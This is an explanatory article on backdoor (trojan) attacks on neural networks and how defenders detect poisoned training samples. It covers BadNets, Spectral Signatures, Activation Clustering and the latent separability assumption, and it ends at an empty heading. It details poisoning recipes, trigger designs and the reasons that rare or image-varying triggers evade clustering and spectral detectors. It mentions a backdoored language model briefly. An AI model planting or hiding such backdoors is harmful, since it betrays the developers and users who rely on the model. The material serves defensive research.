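# Detecting backdoors in neural networks, and the assumption that poisoned and clean samples separate in latent space

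## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender inspect?

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most work on detection still concerns these networks, though attacks now also exist for speech, malware detection and language models.

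### An attack with 250 images

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in networks trained on it. In one example, the attacker takes pictures of planes, turns one pixel near the bottom right corner grey, and adds the pictures to the training data with the label "bird". The grey pixel is the trigger. "Bird" is the target class, the label the attacker wants, and each altered picture is a poisoned sample. A user who doesn't know about the poisoning then trains a network on all the images in the usual way. Once the network is in use, any picture with the grey pixel is a triggered input.

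Adding 250 poisoned samples, 5% of the size of the target class and about 0.5% of the whole training set, was enough to implant a backdoor. The networks still classified 92 to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, as many as networks trained on clean data, and they put close to 90% of triggered test images into the target class. That share ranged from 74.2% to 99.8% across the settings that Tran and colleagues tabulate with 250 poisoned samples. For the grey pixel on planes, and for a brown pixel on cars labelled "cat", 250 samples fell short of their threshold of roughly 90%, and it took 500 to reach it. Networks trained on clean data put only 0 to 8% of the same triggered images into the target class, so the pixel has little effect without the poisoned training samples.

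NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the first attack of this kind to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits and then a system that recognises US road signs. For the road signs, they added a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, to training pictures of stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit". The three resulting networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the altered stop signs as speed limits. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

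Accuracy tests did not expose these networks because a test set of ordinary pictures contains no trigger, so it measures only the behaviour that the attacker left alone. In the digit experiments with a single target class, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. Among the three road-sign networks, only the one with the bomb trigger lost more than a percentage point of average accuracy. Gu and colleagues illustrate how a backdoor works with two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, and a final stage that overrides the classifier whenever the trigger is present. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the design, but training on poisoned data fits both tasks into a single set of weights.

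### Where the detectors look

Many detectors work from what happens inside the network, and for that purpose it helps to cut the network in two. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, make the cut just before the last layer:

```
image
  ↓
feature extractor       (every layer except the last)
  ↓
latent representation   (a vector of numbers)
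  ↓
final linear layer      (one weighted sum per class)
  ↓
class scores → the class with the highest score
```

The network computes F(x) = l(f(x)), where f is the feature extractor, l is the final layer, and f(x) is the latent representation of the input x. In the digit classifier from *BadNets*, the last hidden layer has 512 neurons, so f(x) is a list of 512 activations, which the final layer turns into ten class scores.

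The final layer only adds up those numbers with fixed weights. For the network to classify a plane with a grey pixel as a bird, the image's latent representation must already lie on the bird side of the boundary when it reaches that layer. Real birds lie there too, though for a different reason, and a family of detectors relies on the two forming distinct groups (the latent separability assumption). Defenders usually inspect the layer before the output, but Tran and colleagues tried many of the later layers and reported results from one slightly further back, where their method removed the most poisoned images on average.

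### Who the attacker is

A data-only attacker can add samples to a training set but does not control the training. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) considers malicious data curators, crowdsourcing workers, or any compromised source from which a developer collects data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes someone who posts a poisoned dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face, sites where developers share code, data and models, and waits for a victim to download it. Tran and colleagues assume a data-only attacker who knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm, and lacks only control over the training run.

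Other attackers train the model themselves or supply a finished one. Gu and colleagues considered this case because many users rent training from a cloud provider or download a ready-made network and adapt it. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this full control. The attacker can still poison the data, but can also choose the training settings and rewrite the loss function, the quantity minimised during training. Some attackers skip training and edit the weights directly. A backdoor can also survive when a user adapts a downloaded model. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, it correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger.

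In a dirty-label attack, the attacker gives the poisoned samples the wrong label, as with the planes labelled "bird", and a person looking through the bird class would find them. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters pictures that do belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. NIST considers clean-label attacks the more realistic threat, though they typically take more poisoned samples. A source-specific backdoor responds to the trigger only on inputs from certain classes, so a grey pixel might make the model classify planes as birds without affecting how it classifies cars. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain (2025)* lists small patches, faint overlays, natural accessories such as glasses, and slight geometric warps of the whole image as triggers.

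It is hard to judge how likely these attacks are outside a laboratory. NIST says poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but notes that someone with a modest budget could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. The cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and mislabelled ransomware on the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and in NIST's account none of the attackers planted a trigger.

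### What the defender can do

A defender who trains the model can screen the training set. Methods that use latent representations begin by training a network on the suspect data. The defender runs every training sample through that network, records the activations, discards the samples that look out of place, and trains again on the rest. This requires the data, the labels and access to the network's internals, all of which the defender has. It does not require a clean reference set (samples known to be unpoisoned), and Chen and colleagues present this as the main advantage of their method. They note that earlier defences assumed between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted images for MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, whose entire training set is 60,000 images.

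Someone who bought the model without seeing its training data can instead screen inputs as they arrive and reject suspicious ones. Some methods read the model's activations, while others need only its outputs. STRIP, for example, overlays other images on the input and measures how uncertain the predictions become, on the theory that a trigger overrides the rest of the picture. Speed matters more here than in screening a dataset. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot wait long for a result. Detectors often also need a clean reference set to establish what normal inputs look like. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes trusted clean data as a standard assumption in the field. This assumption is much easier to meet when the defender needs a few hand-checked images than when they need a set the size of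 MNIST.

The remaining task is to judge whether a whole model contains a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, built its TrojAI programme around this question because organisations often acquire models without seeing the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any inputs. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference sets to compare against, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would activate the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, but it requires a lot of computation.

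A positive verdict on a model also doesn't prove that someone attacked it. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up trigger-like weaknesses without an attacker, for instance by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. The verdict also doesn't identify which training samples or inputs are at fault. Latent separation matters mainly for screening training sets and inputs, where the defender has individual samples to compare. Whole-model inspection has become largely a separate line of work, and TrojAI left the search for poisoned data almost entirely out of scope.

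Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defences act after training and 33% act during it. Defences that act before training and hybrids together make up less than 5%. They regard this focus on defences after training as a mistake, because such a defence has to assume the attack already succeeded.

### Measuring a detector

A handful of measures recur throughout this literature.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
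|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class | 898 of 1,000 triggered images: 89.8% |
| Elimination rate | Share of poisoned samples that a detector removes from the training set | 147 of 150 poisoned samples: 98% |
| Sacrifice rate | Share of clean samples that a detector removes by mistake | 2,100 of 50,000 clean samples: 4.2% |
| True positive rate | Share of poisoned samples or triggered inputs that a detector flags | 95 of 100 triggered inputs: 95% |
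| False positive rate | Share of clean samples or inputs that a detector flags | 18 of 900 clean inputs: 2% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one | Triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, clean ones 0.5 and 0.1; three of the four pairs are in the right order: 0.75 |

Elimination and sacrifice rates are the true and false positive rates of a detector that screens a training set. Guo and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class when they calculate the attack success rate, because classifying those images as the target class isn't evidence that the attack worked. Most detectors give each sample a score and flag those above a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under that curve.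 An area of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on the task. Qi and colleagues tested the detector of Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples of the *BadNets* type. On average, it removed 98.0% of the poisoned samples and 4.2% of the clean ones. With 50,000 clean images, that is about fourteen good images discarded for every bad one. Losing that many images hardly matters in a training set. After retraining, accuracy was 91.4%, against 91.5% before, and attack success fell from 99.9% to 1.3%. False positives matter more in a filter on live inputs. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a false positive rate of 2% produces about 200 false alarms for each real attack. A high AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would be impractical to use.

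Elimination rates need similar care, because some attacks need fewer surviving samples than others to rebuild the backdoor. In one of Tran and colleagues' runs, the detector removed 77% of the 250 poisoned images. After retraining with the remaining 57, the network classified only 2.0% of triggered images as the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. Qi and colleagues ran the same detector against an attack whose trigger changes from image to image. It removed 87.8% of the 150 poisoned samples, but the roughly 18 that remained were enough for the attack to succeed 72.4% of the time.

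## Why would poisoned and clean samples separate inside a network?

Many different latent representations can give "bird" the highest score, so a backdoored network need not represent real birds and altered planes alike. Qi and colleagues state the latent separability assumption precisely. For a network trained in the ordinary way on the poisoned dataset, let H(c) be the set of latent representations of all training samples labelled c:

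```
H(c) = { f(x) : x is a training sample labelled c }
```

The assumption holds if the poisoned and clean samples in the target class form separate clusters, and H(c) forms a single cluster for every other class c. Classes follow the dataset's labels, so the altered planes, which are labeled as birds, belong to H(bird).

The other classes must not split, because the defender doesn't know which class is the target and has to look for one that splits. If clean classes split too, for instance if a bird class divides into close-ups and birds in flight, a split is not evidence of poisoning.

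Each clean class should form one cluster, because when a classifier has trained until it makes almost no errors on its training data, the last-layer representations of each class concentrate around the class mean. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) describes this effect, called neural collapse. It makes the split in the target class harder to explain, since the altered planes are also labelled "bird" and training should pull them onto the real birds. This partly happens, as the same paper found that a trigger moves images towards the mean of the target class. However, *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) found that every backdoored model it examined had collapsed less than clean models on at least one measure. Separation in the last layer therefore seems to depend on the collapse remaining incomplete.

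### Three explanations

One explanation is that the trigger produces a dominant signal. Suppose the wings and fuselage in a picture put "plane" six points ahead of "bird" in the final layer's sum. If the trigger is a grey pixel, it must add more than six points in favour of "bird" to reverse the result. Pictures of real birds lack this contribution, so the altered planes lie far from them in the direction that carries the trigger's signal. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies this signal because the trigger alone is a strong indicator of the label. Their detector worked on latent representations but failed on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between pictures hid the trigger. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by working through a small network by hand. To fit the poisoned samples in that network, the neuron that responds to the trigger needs a much larger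 weight than the neurons that respond to normal features.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, show how such a signal could arise during training. They analyse a model with a single neuron:

```
score(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c
```

The training data come from two bell-shaped classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those samples by a trigger of strength A, and gives them the other class's label. The model includes a squared term, with weight β, that responds to inputs far out in the direction u. Training sets β to zero on clean data. On poisoned data, β grows roughly in proportion to πA², so the poisoning creates a trigger detector that the clean model lacks. A triggered input lies about A units along u, so the squared term changes its score by an amount proportional to πA⁴. In a purely linear model, the change is proportional to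 πA². Doubling the trigger's strength multiplies the squared term's effect by 16 and the linear model's by 4, until both level off.

In Seddik and Seddik's MNIST experiment, with 1% of one digit's samples poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it. Their proof sets u to the best direction for detecting the trigger. When they let training choose u instead, its overlap with the trigger reached 60 to 95% of the maximum. The model explains how a strong trigger signal can develop, but it has only a single neuron, so it doesn't establish that samples in a deep network will form clusters.

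Another explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. It fits the poisoned samples with a separate rule, "grey pixel means bird", that ignores wings, beaks and fuselages. Qi and colleagues point out that the network is then learning two nearly unrelated tasks, and nothing in the training requires it to represent their samples similarly. They treat this explanation as complementary to the dominant-signal one, which concerns how strong the trigger's contribution is rather than whether the network uses anything else.

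Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, that poisoned samples retain the features of their original class. In a poisoned image of a plane, for example, the network detects both the plane and a grey pixel, and the combination leads it to classify the image as a bird. Images of real birds have neither feature, so their activations differ.

### Testing the explanations against each other

If the network needed both the plane and the pixel, the pixel should have little effect on a picture of a ship. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in *Demon in the Variant*, using GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. They pasted a box-shaped trigger onto 200 images, 0.5% of the training set, all from one source class, and gave them the target label. The trained network put 99.6% of triggered images from that source class into the target class. When they added the trigger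 to images from all classes, the network put 54.6% of them into the target class, although the training set contained no triggered images from most classes.

They then pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class. The network assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class, even when all the poisoned training samples had come from one source class. The trigger is therefore enough by itself to produce the target label, which rules out a strict version of the retained-features explanation.

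The trigger sent 98.7% of random images to the target class but only 54.6% of real traffic signs, apparently because real signs have features that favour other classes and can override the trigger. We would expect such a gap if the trigger had to outweigh competing features, especially if training had made it only strong enough to outweigh those of one class. A shortcut that ignored everything except the trigger would not produce this gap. The results with more poisoned data fit this reading. With 2,000 poisoned images from a single class, the trigger's success rate across all classes rose only to 67.1%. With 2,000 images spread over ten classes, it reached 95.8%.

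In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples come from the target class, so any original features they retain are the same as those of their clean neighbours. If retained features were the only cause of separation, the two groups should stay mixed. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack on CIFAR-10, which changes the strength of certain spatial frequencies in target-class images. The poisoned samples still formed a group well apart from the clean ones. Li and colleagues also estimated how much information an image's representations with and without the trigger share. As they strengthened the trigger, attack success rose to around 100% and the shared information fell to its minimum.

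The original content can still survive at some layers of the network. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) took 100 pairs of images, each pair with and without the trigger, and calculated the average difference between their activations at a given layer. They then subtracted that average from the activations of triggered images and ran the remaining layers as usual. They tested seven attacks, and in over half of their configurations, correcting the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within 1% of accuracy on clean ones. The worst result was 84.1%, against 97.5% on clean images. So the trigger shifts different images in much the same direction, and enough of the original class survives at some layer for the network to recover the right answer. The best layer depended on the attack. Li and colleagues measured the output of the whole feature extractor,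 and the original content may fade between the middle of the network and that point.

In ordinary attacks, the trigger's own signal looks like the main cause of separation, and features retained from the original class sometimes add to it. An attacker can also design a backdoor to depend on the original class, as in a source-specific backdoor.

Telling a dominant signal from a shortcut is harder. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and found that, in the first few passes through the data, the training loss always fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. A shortcut would have this effect because it is an easy rule to learn, but so would a dominant signal. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task were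 orthogonal, meaning that a small training step on one leaves the other almost unchanged. This independence between the tasks favours the shortcut explanation more directly.

### The training method and the layer

None of the three explanations makes separation inevitable. Li and colleagues compared supervised training with contrastive learning, which uses no labels. A contrastive method makes two altered copies of an image and trains the network to give the copies similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. Under supervised training, poisoned samples were no more common among the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images than samples from an unrelated class, but under contrastive training they were much more common. For one contrastive method on CIFAR-100, they made up about 31% of the neighbours, roughly the same share as the target class's own clean images.

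Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. The supervised loss depends only on the predicted label, so it doesn't require poisoned and clean samples to lie close together. A contrastive attack has no labels to use and works by making the representations overlap. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) also concludes that poisoned samples cluster mostly because of supervised training of the whole network, which ties the trigger's features to the target label.

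It is less clear which layer to examine. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) found that the gap between clean and poisoned samples widened through successive layers up to the one where the trigger took effect, after which the poisoned samples moved towards the target class. For the *BadNets* attack, the two groups were similar by the last layer of the feature extractor. *FLARE* (2024) compared *BadNets* with an attack that warps the whole image and found no layer at which poisoned and clean samples consistently separated.

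Qi and colleagues, by contrast, measured clear separation for *BadNets* in the layer just before the output. They used a different network and far fewer poisoned samples than *FLARE*, which poisoned 10% of the data, and they measured distances, whereas the layer-wise study compared directions. Any of these differences may explain the disagreement. The explanations above give no reason to expect the greatest separation in the last layer, even though most detectors use it.

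### The silhouette score

Qi and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the other group. The sample's score is

```
s = (b − a) / max(a, b)
```

and the score for the whole set is the average over all samples. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. It can be negative if samples lie nearer to the other group than to their own.

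Suppose a network's latent representation has only one activation. Its values are 0, 1 and 2 for three clean samples, and 7 and 8 for two poisoned samples.

| Sample | Value | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.80 |
| Clean | 1 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.85 |
| Clean | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.73 |
| Poisoned | 7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Poisoned | 8 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.86 |

The average score is 0.81, but it falls to 0.47 if the poisoned samples move to 3 and 4. The clean sample at 2 then scores 0, because its average distance to the other samples in its own group equals its average distance to the poisoned samples.

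Qi and colleagues calculated the score for the target class in CIFAR-10, knowing which samples were poisoned. *BadNets* scored 0.47, a clean-label attack 0.40, a source-specific attack 0.29, and an attack that blends a faint picture over the whole image 0.26. The clean-label result is further evidence that separation doesn't depend on features from another class.

Chen and colleagues use the k-means algorithm to divide each class into two clusters, then use the same score to measure how well the division fits. The algorithm returns two clusters even when the class contains no poison, so they need a threshold to decide whether a split is real. They suggest a value between 0.10 and 0.15 if the defender has no clean data for comparison. This threshold doesn't apply to the scores in Qi and colleagues' study, because those describe the true poisoned and clean groups and a defender cannot calculate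 them.

### Three meanings of "separable"

Researchers use "separable" for three claims of different strength. The strongest is that an algorithm can find the poisoned samples without labels that mark them as poisoned. A weaker claim is that a linear boundary fitted with those labels can divide the poisoned samples from the clean ones. The weakest is that the two groups differ statistically in some way.

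The strongest claim can fail even when the linear one holds, as in the example with poisoned samples at 3 and 4. A boundary at 2.5 separates the groups perfectly, but a defender without labels sees five evenly spaced points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and has no reason to split them there. Five clean samples could have the same values, and splitting them at 2.5 would give the same silhouette score of 0.47.

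In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the ISSBA attack, whose trigger varies from image to image, had a silhouette score of 0.39 when they used the true labels for poisoned and clean samples. Chen and colleagues' clustering method nevertheless removed none of the poisoned samples. Another detector removed all of them, so whether a detector can find the clusters without labels also depends on its algorithm.

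Poisoned samples are harder to find without labels when they make up a smaller share of their class. Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if the squared distance between the poisoned and clean means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. This distance is about 11σ for a 5% share and 24σ for a 1% share, though detectors can succeed with smaller gaps. If the labels are known and the two groups are bell-shaped, a gap of 4σ is enough for a boundary halfway between them to classify about 98% of each group correctly, regardless of the poisoned share.

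A detector that screens a training set needs the strongest kind of separability because it has to find out which samples are poisoned. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically. If the defender already knows which samples are poisoned, a standard formula gives the best dividing plane. If not, the defender has to estimate the two groups and which group each sample belongs to at the same time.

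A probe needs only a linear boundary between poisoned and clean samples, because whoever trains it provides examples of both. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) trained a probe on a language model that reasons in latent vectors instead of words. An attempt to hide the backdoor shrank the distance between triggered and clean representations sixteenfold, but the probe still achieved an AUROC of 1.

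A probe's accuracy on its training samples proves little, because a linear boundary in 512 dimensions can fit any labelling of up to 513 points in general position. The probe has to work on new samples. Even if it does, a defender without labelled poisoned examples might not have been able to find the same boundary.

Clean and poisoned samples can also differ when no linear boundary separates them. For example, clean samples might spread along a horizontal line and poisoned samples along a vertical line that crosses it in the middle. Both groups have the same mean, and no straight line separates them, but they vary in different directions. *PiDAn* (2022) bases its detector on a similar assumption, that clean and poisoned representations lie near different linear subspaces that are not clearly separated.

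Poisoned and clean samples can be separable even when a plot shows no clusters. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) projected a speech model's representations onto a few directions of greatest variation and reports no apparent cluster of poisoned samples in one task. A detector that clusters along those directions would probably miss the poisoned samples, but a probe might still find a boundary along a direction that the plot leaves out.

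## How do clustering and spectral methods find poisoned training samples?

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, both published in 2018, look for poisoned samples that are separated enough from clean ones to be found without labels that mark them as poisoned. Both methods start from a network trained on all the suspect data and examine one class at a time. Activation Clustering divides each class into two groups and tests whether one of them is poisoned. Spectral Signatures ranks the samples in each class along a single direction and discards the most extreme.

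### Activation Clustering

Chen and colleagues pass every training sample through the trained network, record the activations of the last hidden layer and sort them by class. They use only that layer because including earlier layers worsened detection on MNIST. Early layers respond to low-level features, which carry little information about poisoning and may add noise.

The next step reduces the number of dimensions. A layer can have hundreds of activations, and with that many dimensions it is hard to tell a point's near neighbours from its far ones by distance. Independent component analysis (ICA) replaces the activations with a few new coordinates that are as statistically independent of each other as possible. Chen and colleagues used ten coordinates, and six or fourteen worked about as well. ICA worked better than principal component analysis, the more common technique, which keeps the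 directions of greatest variance.

The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters. It places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues propose three rules for this.

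Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the samples left out. If those samples are ordinary birds, a network trained on other birds should classify most of them as birds. If they are planes with a grey pixel, labelled as birds, the new network hasn't learned to associate the pixel with birds and should classify most of them as planes. The score is the number of samples that receive their own label, divided by the number that receive the most common other label. With 10 images classified as birds and 220 as planes, the score is 10/220, or about 0.05. A score below the suggested threshold of 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. The most common other label also shows which class the attacker took the images from.

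The size rule, which takes less computation, treats a cluster as poisoned if it holds less than a set share of the class. The defender sets that share to the largest fraction an attacker could have poisoned. The third rule treats the smaller cluster as poisoned if the silhouette score shows that two clusters fit the data well.

Chen and colleagues compared the rules on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version:

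| Measure | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of samples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only reclassification separates poisoned classes from clean ones by a comfortable margin. A class of warning signs that was 30% poison split into clusters of 29% and 71%, while clean images of the digit 4 split into clusters of 30% and 70%. The silhouette score of the warning signs was 0.09 with or without poison. A silhouette threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without flagging any clean ones, but lowering it to 0.10 would have flagged three clean classes.

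Reclassification requires training another network, and it relies on the poisoned samples being mislabeled. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images labeled as birds do show birds, so the new network may well classify them as birds, and the cluster would pass as clean.

### Tests on digits, road signs and film reviews

In the main MNIST experiment, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and the attacker labelled each triggered digit as the next one up. With 10% of every class poisoned, Activation Clustering put 99.97% of samples in the correct group. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way was 58.6% accurate, which is worse than the 90% achieved by calling every sample clean. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the elimination rate and the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for pixels. When Chen and colleagues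 poisoned a third of each class, accuracy on raw pixels rose to 90.8%, so on images this simple, clustering can detect a large enough group of poisoned samples without a network.

The road-sign test repeated the Post-it attack on stop signs from *BadNets*. The method separated poisoned from clean signs perfectly at 15% and 33% poisoning. At 10% or less, the network did not learn the backdoor, so there was no backdoor to detect. For film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the attack added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method again detected the poisoned samples perfectly, with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

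A person can check the result by looking at what a cluster contains. In the film-review experiment, a standard technique for extracting topics from text found the trigger word in the smaller cluster, along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. For images, a person can look at the average of the pictures in a cluster, which for one cluster labelled 0 was visibly a 9.

Chen and colleagues' clustering method could separate poisoned samples from clean ones even when the clean samples had natural subgroups. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the method sorted 99.9% of samples correctly. They suggest that a network has no reason to learn the difference between digits that share a label, but must learn to tell the poisoned samples' original class from the target class. Poisoned samples did lie close to clean samples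 of their original class in this experiment.

After detection, the defender can delete the poisoned samples and retrain, or correct their labels and continue training. On MNIST, continued training took 14 passes through the relabelled samples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. The error rate on a test set of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

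These results are strong, but they come from easy cases. Every attack used a fixed, visible trigger and wrong labels, and the poison made up about a tenth of the target class or more. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* notes that a trigger can avoid leaving a strong cluster or spectral signature if it varies between samples or spreads its effect over many neurons.

### Spectral Signatures

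Tran and colleagues score each sample instead of dividing the class into groups. If R(x) is the latent representation of sample x, the calculation for one class is

```
R̄        = average of R(x) over the class
v        = unit vector along which R(x) − R̄ varies most
score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²
```

The direction v is the top singular vector of the centred data, computed by singular value decomposition. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average along v. The defender chooses ε, an upper limit on the poisoned share of the class, removes the fraction 1.5ε of samples with the highest scores, and retrains the network from scratch.

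The previous section's example had a single activation, with values of 0, 1 and 2 for clean samples and 7 and 8 for poisoned ones. The average is 3.6, which gives the following scores.

| Sample | Value | Score | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 19.4 | Yes |
| Clean | 0 | 13.0 | Yes |
| Poisoned | 7 | 11.6 | Yes |
| Clean | 1 | 6.8 | No |
| Clean | 2 | 2.6 | No |

With two poisoned samples in five, ε is 0.4, and the method removes 1.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 3 samples. Removing only two would have left the poisoned sample at 7 in place. The poisoned samples shift the average towards themselves, which raises the scores of clean samples on the far side. The factor of 1.5 allows for this kind of error. The effect is much smaller when only a few per cent of the class is poisoned.

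How well poisoned and clean images separate depends on the direction used to compare their representations. Tran and colleagues plotted 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images by the length of their representation vectors, by their position along a random direction, and by their position along the top singular vector. The groups overlapped substantially in length and did not separate along the random direction, but they separated clearly along the top singular vector.

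### Why rare poison is hard to find

The poisoned samples have to influence the direction of greatest variance, or the method will score samples along a direction that has nothing to do with the trigger. Along the line between the clean and poisoned averages, the variance of the whole class is

```
variance = natural variance within the groups + ε(1 − ε) × gap²
```

where the gap is the distance between the averages. A small ε makes the last term small however distinctive the trigger is. This is why the guarantee from the previous section, which Tran and colleagues prove for a squared gap of at least 6σ²/ε, demands a wider gap for rarer poison. At that distance, the poison adds nearly 6σ² of variance, while each group's own variance is at most σ², and this pulls v close to the line between the averages.

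The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the share of a group lying more than t from its average in a given direction to at most σ²/t². To keep that share to ε, t must be σ/√ε, which is about 4.5σ for a 5% share and 10σ for a 1% share. The gap between the two groups' averages must be wide enough to leave room for these tails. A second version of the result, for a finite sample instead of an idealised distribution, requires a squared gap of 10σ²/ε.

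| Poisoned share ε | Gap for 6σ²/ε | Gap for 10σ²/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | √60 σ ≈ 7.7σ | 10σ |
| 5% | √120 σ ≈ 11.0σ | 14.1σ |
| 1% | √600 σ ≈ 24.5σ | 31.6σ |

Cutting the poisoned share to a fifth of its value multiplies the required gap by √5, or about 2.2. The number of samples required by the finite version is proportional to 1/ε and to the number of dimensions, apart from a logarithmic factor. These conditions are sufficient, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constants. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, so its bound is very loose for bell-shaped data, whose tails are much thinner than the inequality allows for.

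K-means has a similar weakness. It picks the split that most reduces the average squared distance from each point to its centre. Splitting off the poison reduces that average by ε(1 − ε) × gap², while cutting a bell-shaped clean group in half along its widest direction reduces it by about 0.64(1 − ε)σ². The first reduction is larger only if the gap exceeds roughly 3.6σ when 5% of the samples are poisoned, or 8σ when 1% are. Below that, k-means tends to divide the clean samples evenly and leave the poison inside one half, where the size rule would not flag it. Activation Clustering rescales the data with ICA first, so these figures do not apply to it exactly, but rare poison is a problem there for the same reason. A later detector, SPECTRE, addresses this by whitening the data using estimates that a few outliers cannot distort.

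### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues measured how much the poison changed the variance. Singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, measure the spread of the data along its main directions.

| Class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

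After poisoning, the largest value is 35% higher for birds and 85% higher for cats. In both classes, the second-largest value is now close to what the largest was before poisoning. We would expect this if the poison had added a new main direction and moved the existing ones down one rank.

They then tested 18 backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned samples added to the target class. The detector removed every poisoned sample in 20 of the 36 runs, and left ten or fewer in 33. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93.1%.

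The detector missed the most poisoned samples when the backdoor was weak. It left at most four in runs where attack success before the defence was above 90%, and the six runs that left seven or more were all below 90%. This fits the explanation that the trigger's own signal causes the separation, because a network that has only partly learned the trigger should represent it less strongly. The detector therefore works best on the backdoors that most need removing, at least with simple triggers such as a pixel or a small shape.

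Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to test whether a more varied class would hide the poison. In eight runs, they added poisoned images of cars to this class, and the detector removed all of them. In another eight runs, they labelled poisoned images of pets as cars, and the detector missed between zero and six per run.

### What the defender must know beforehand

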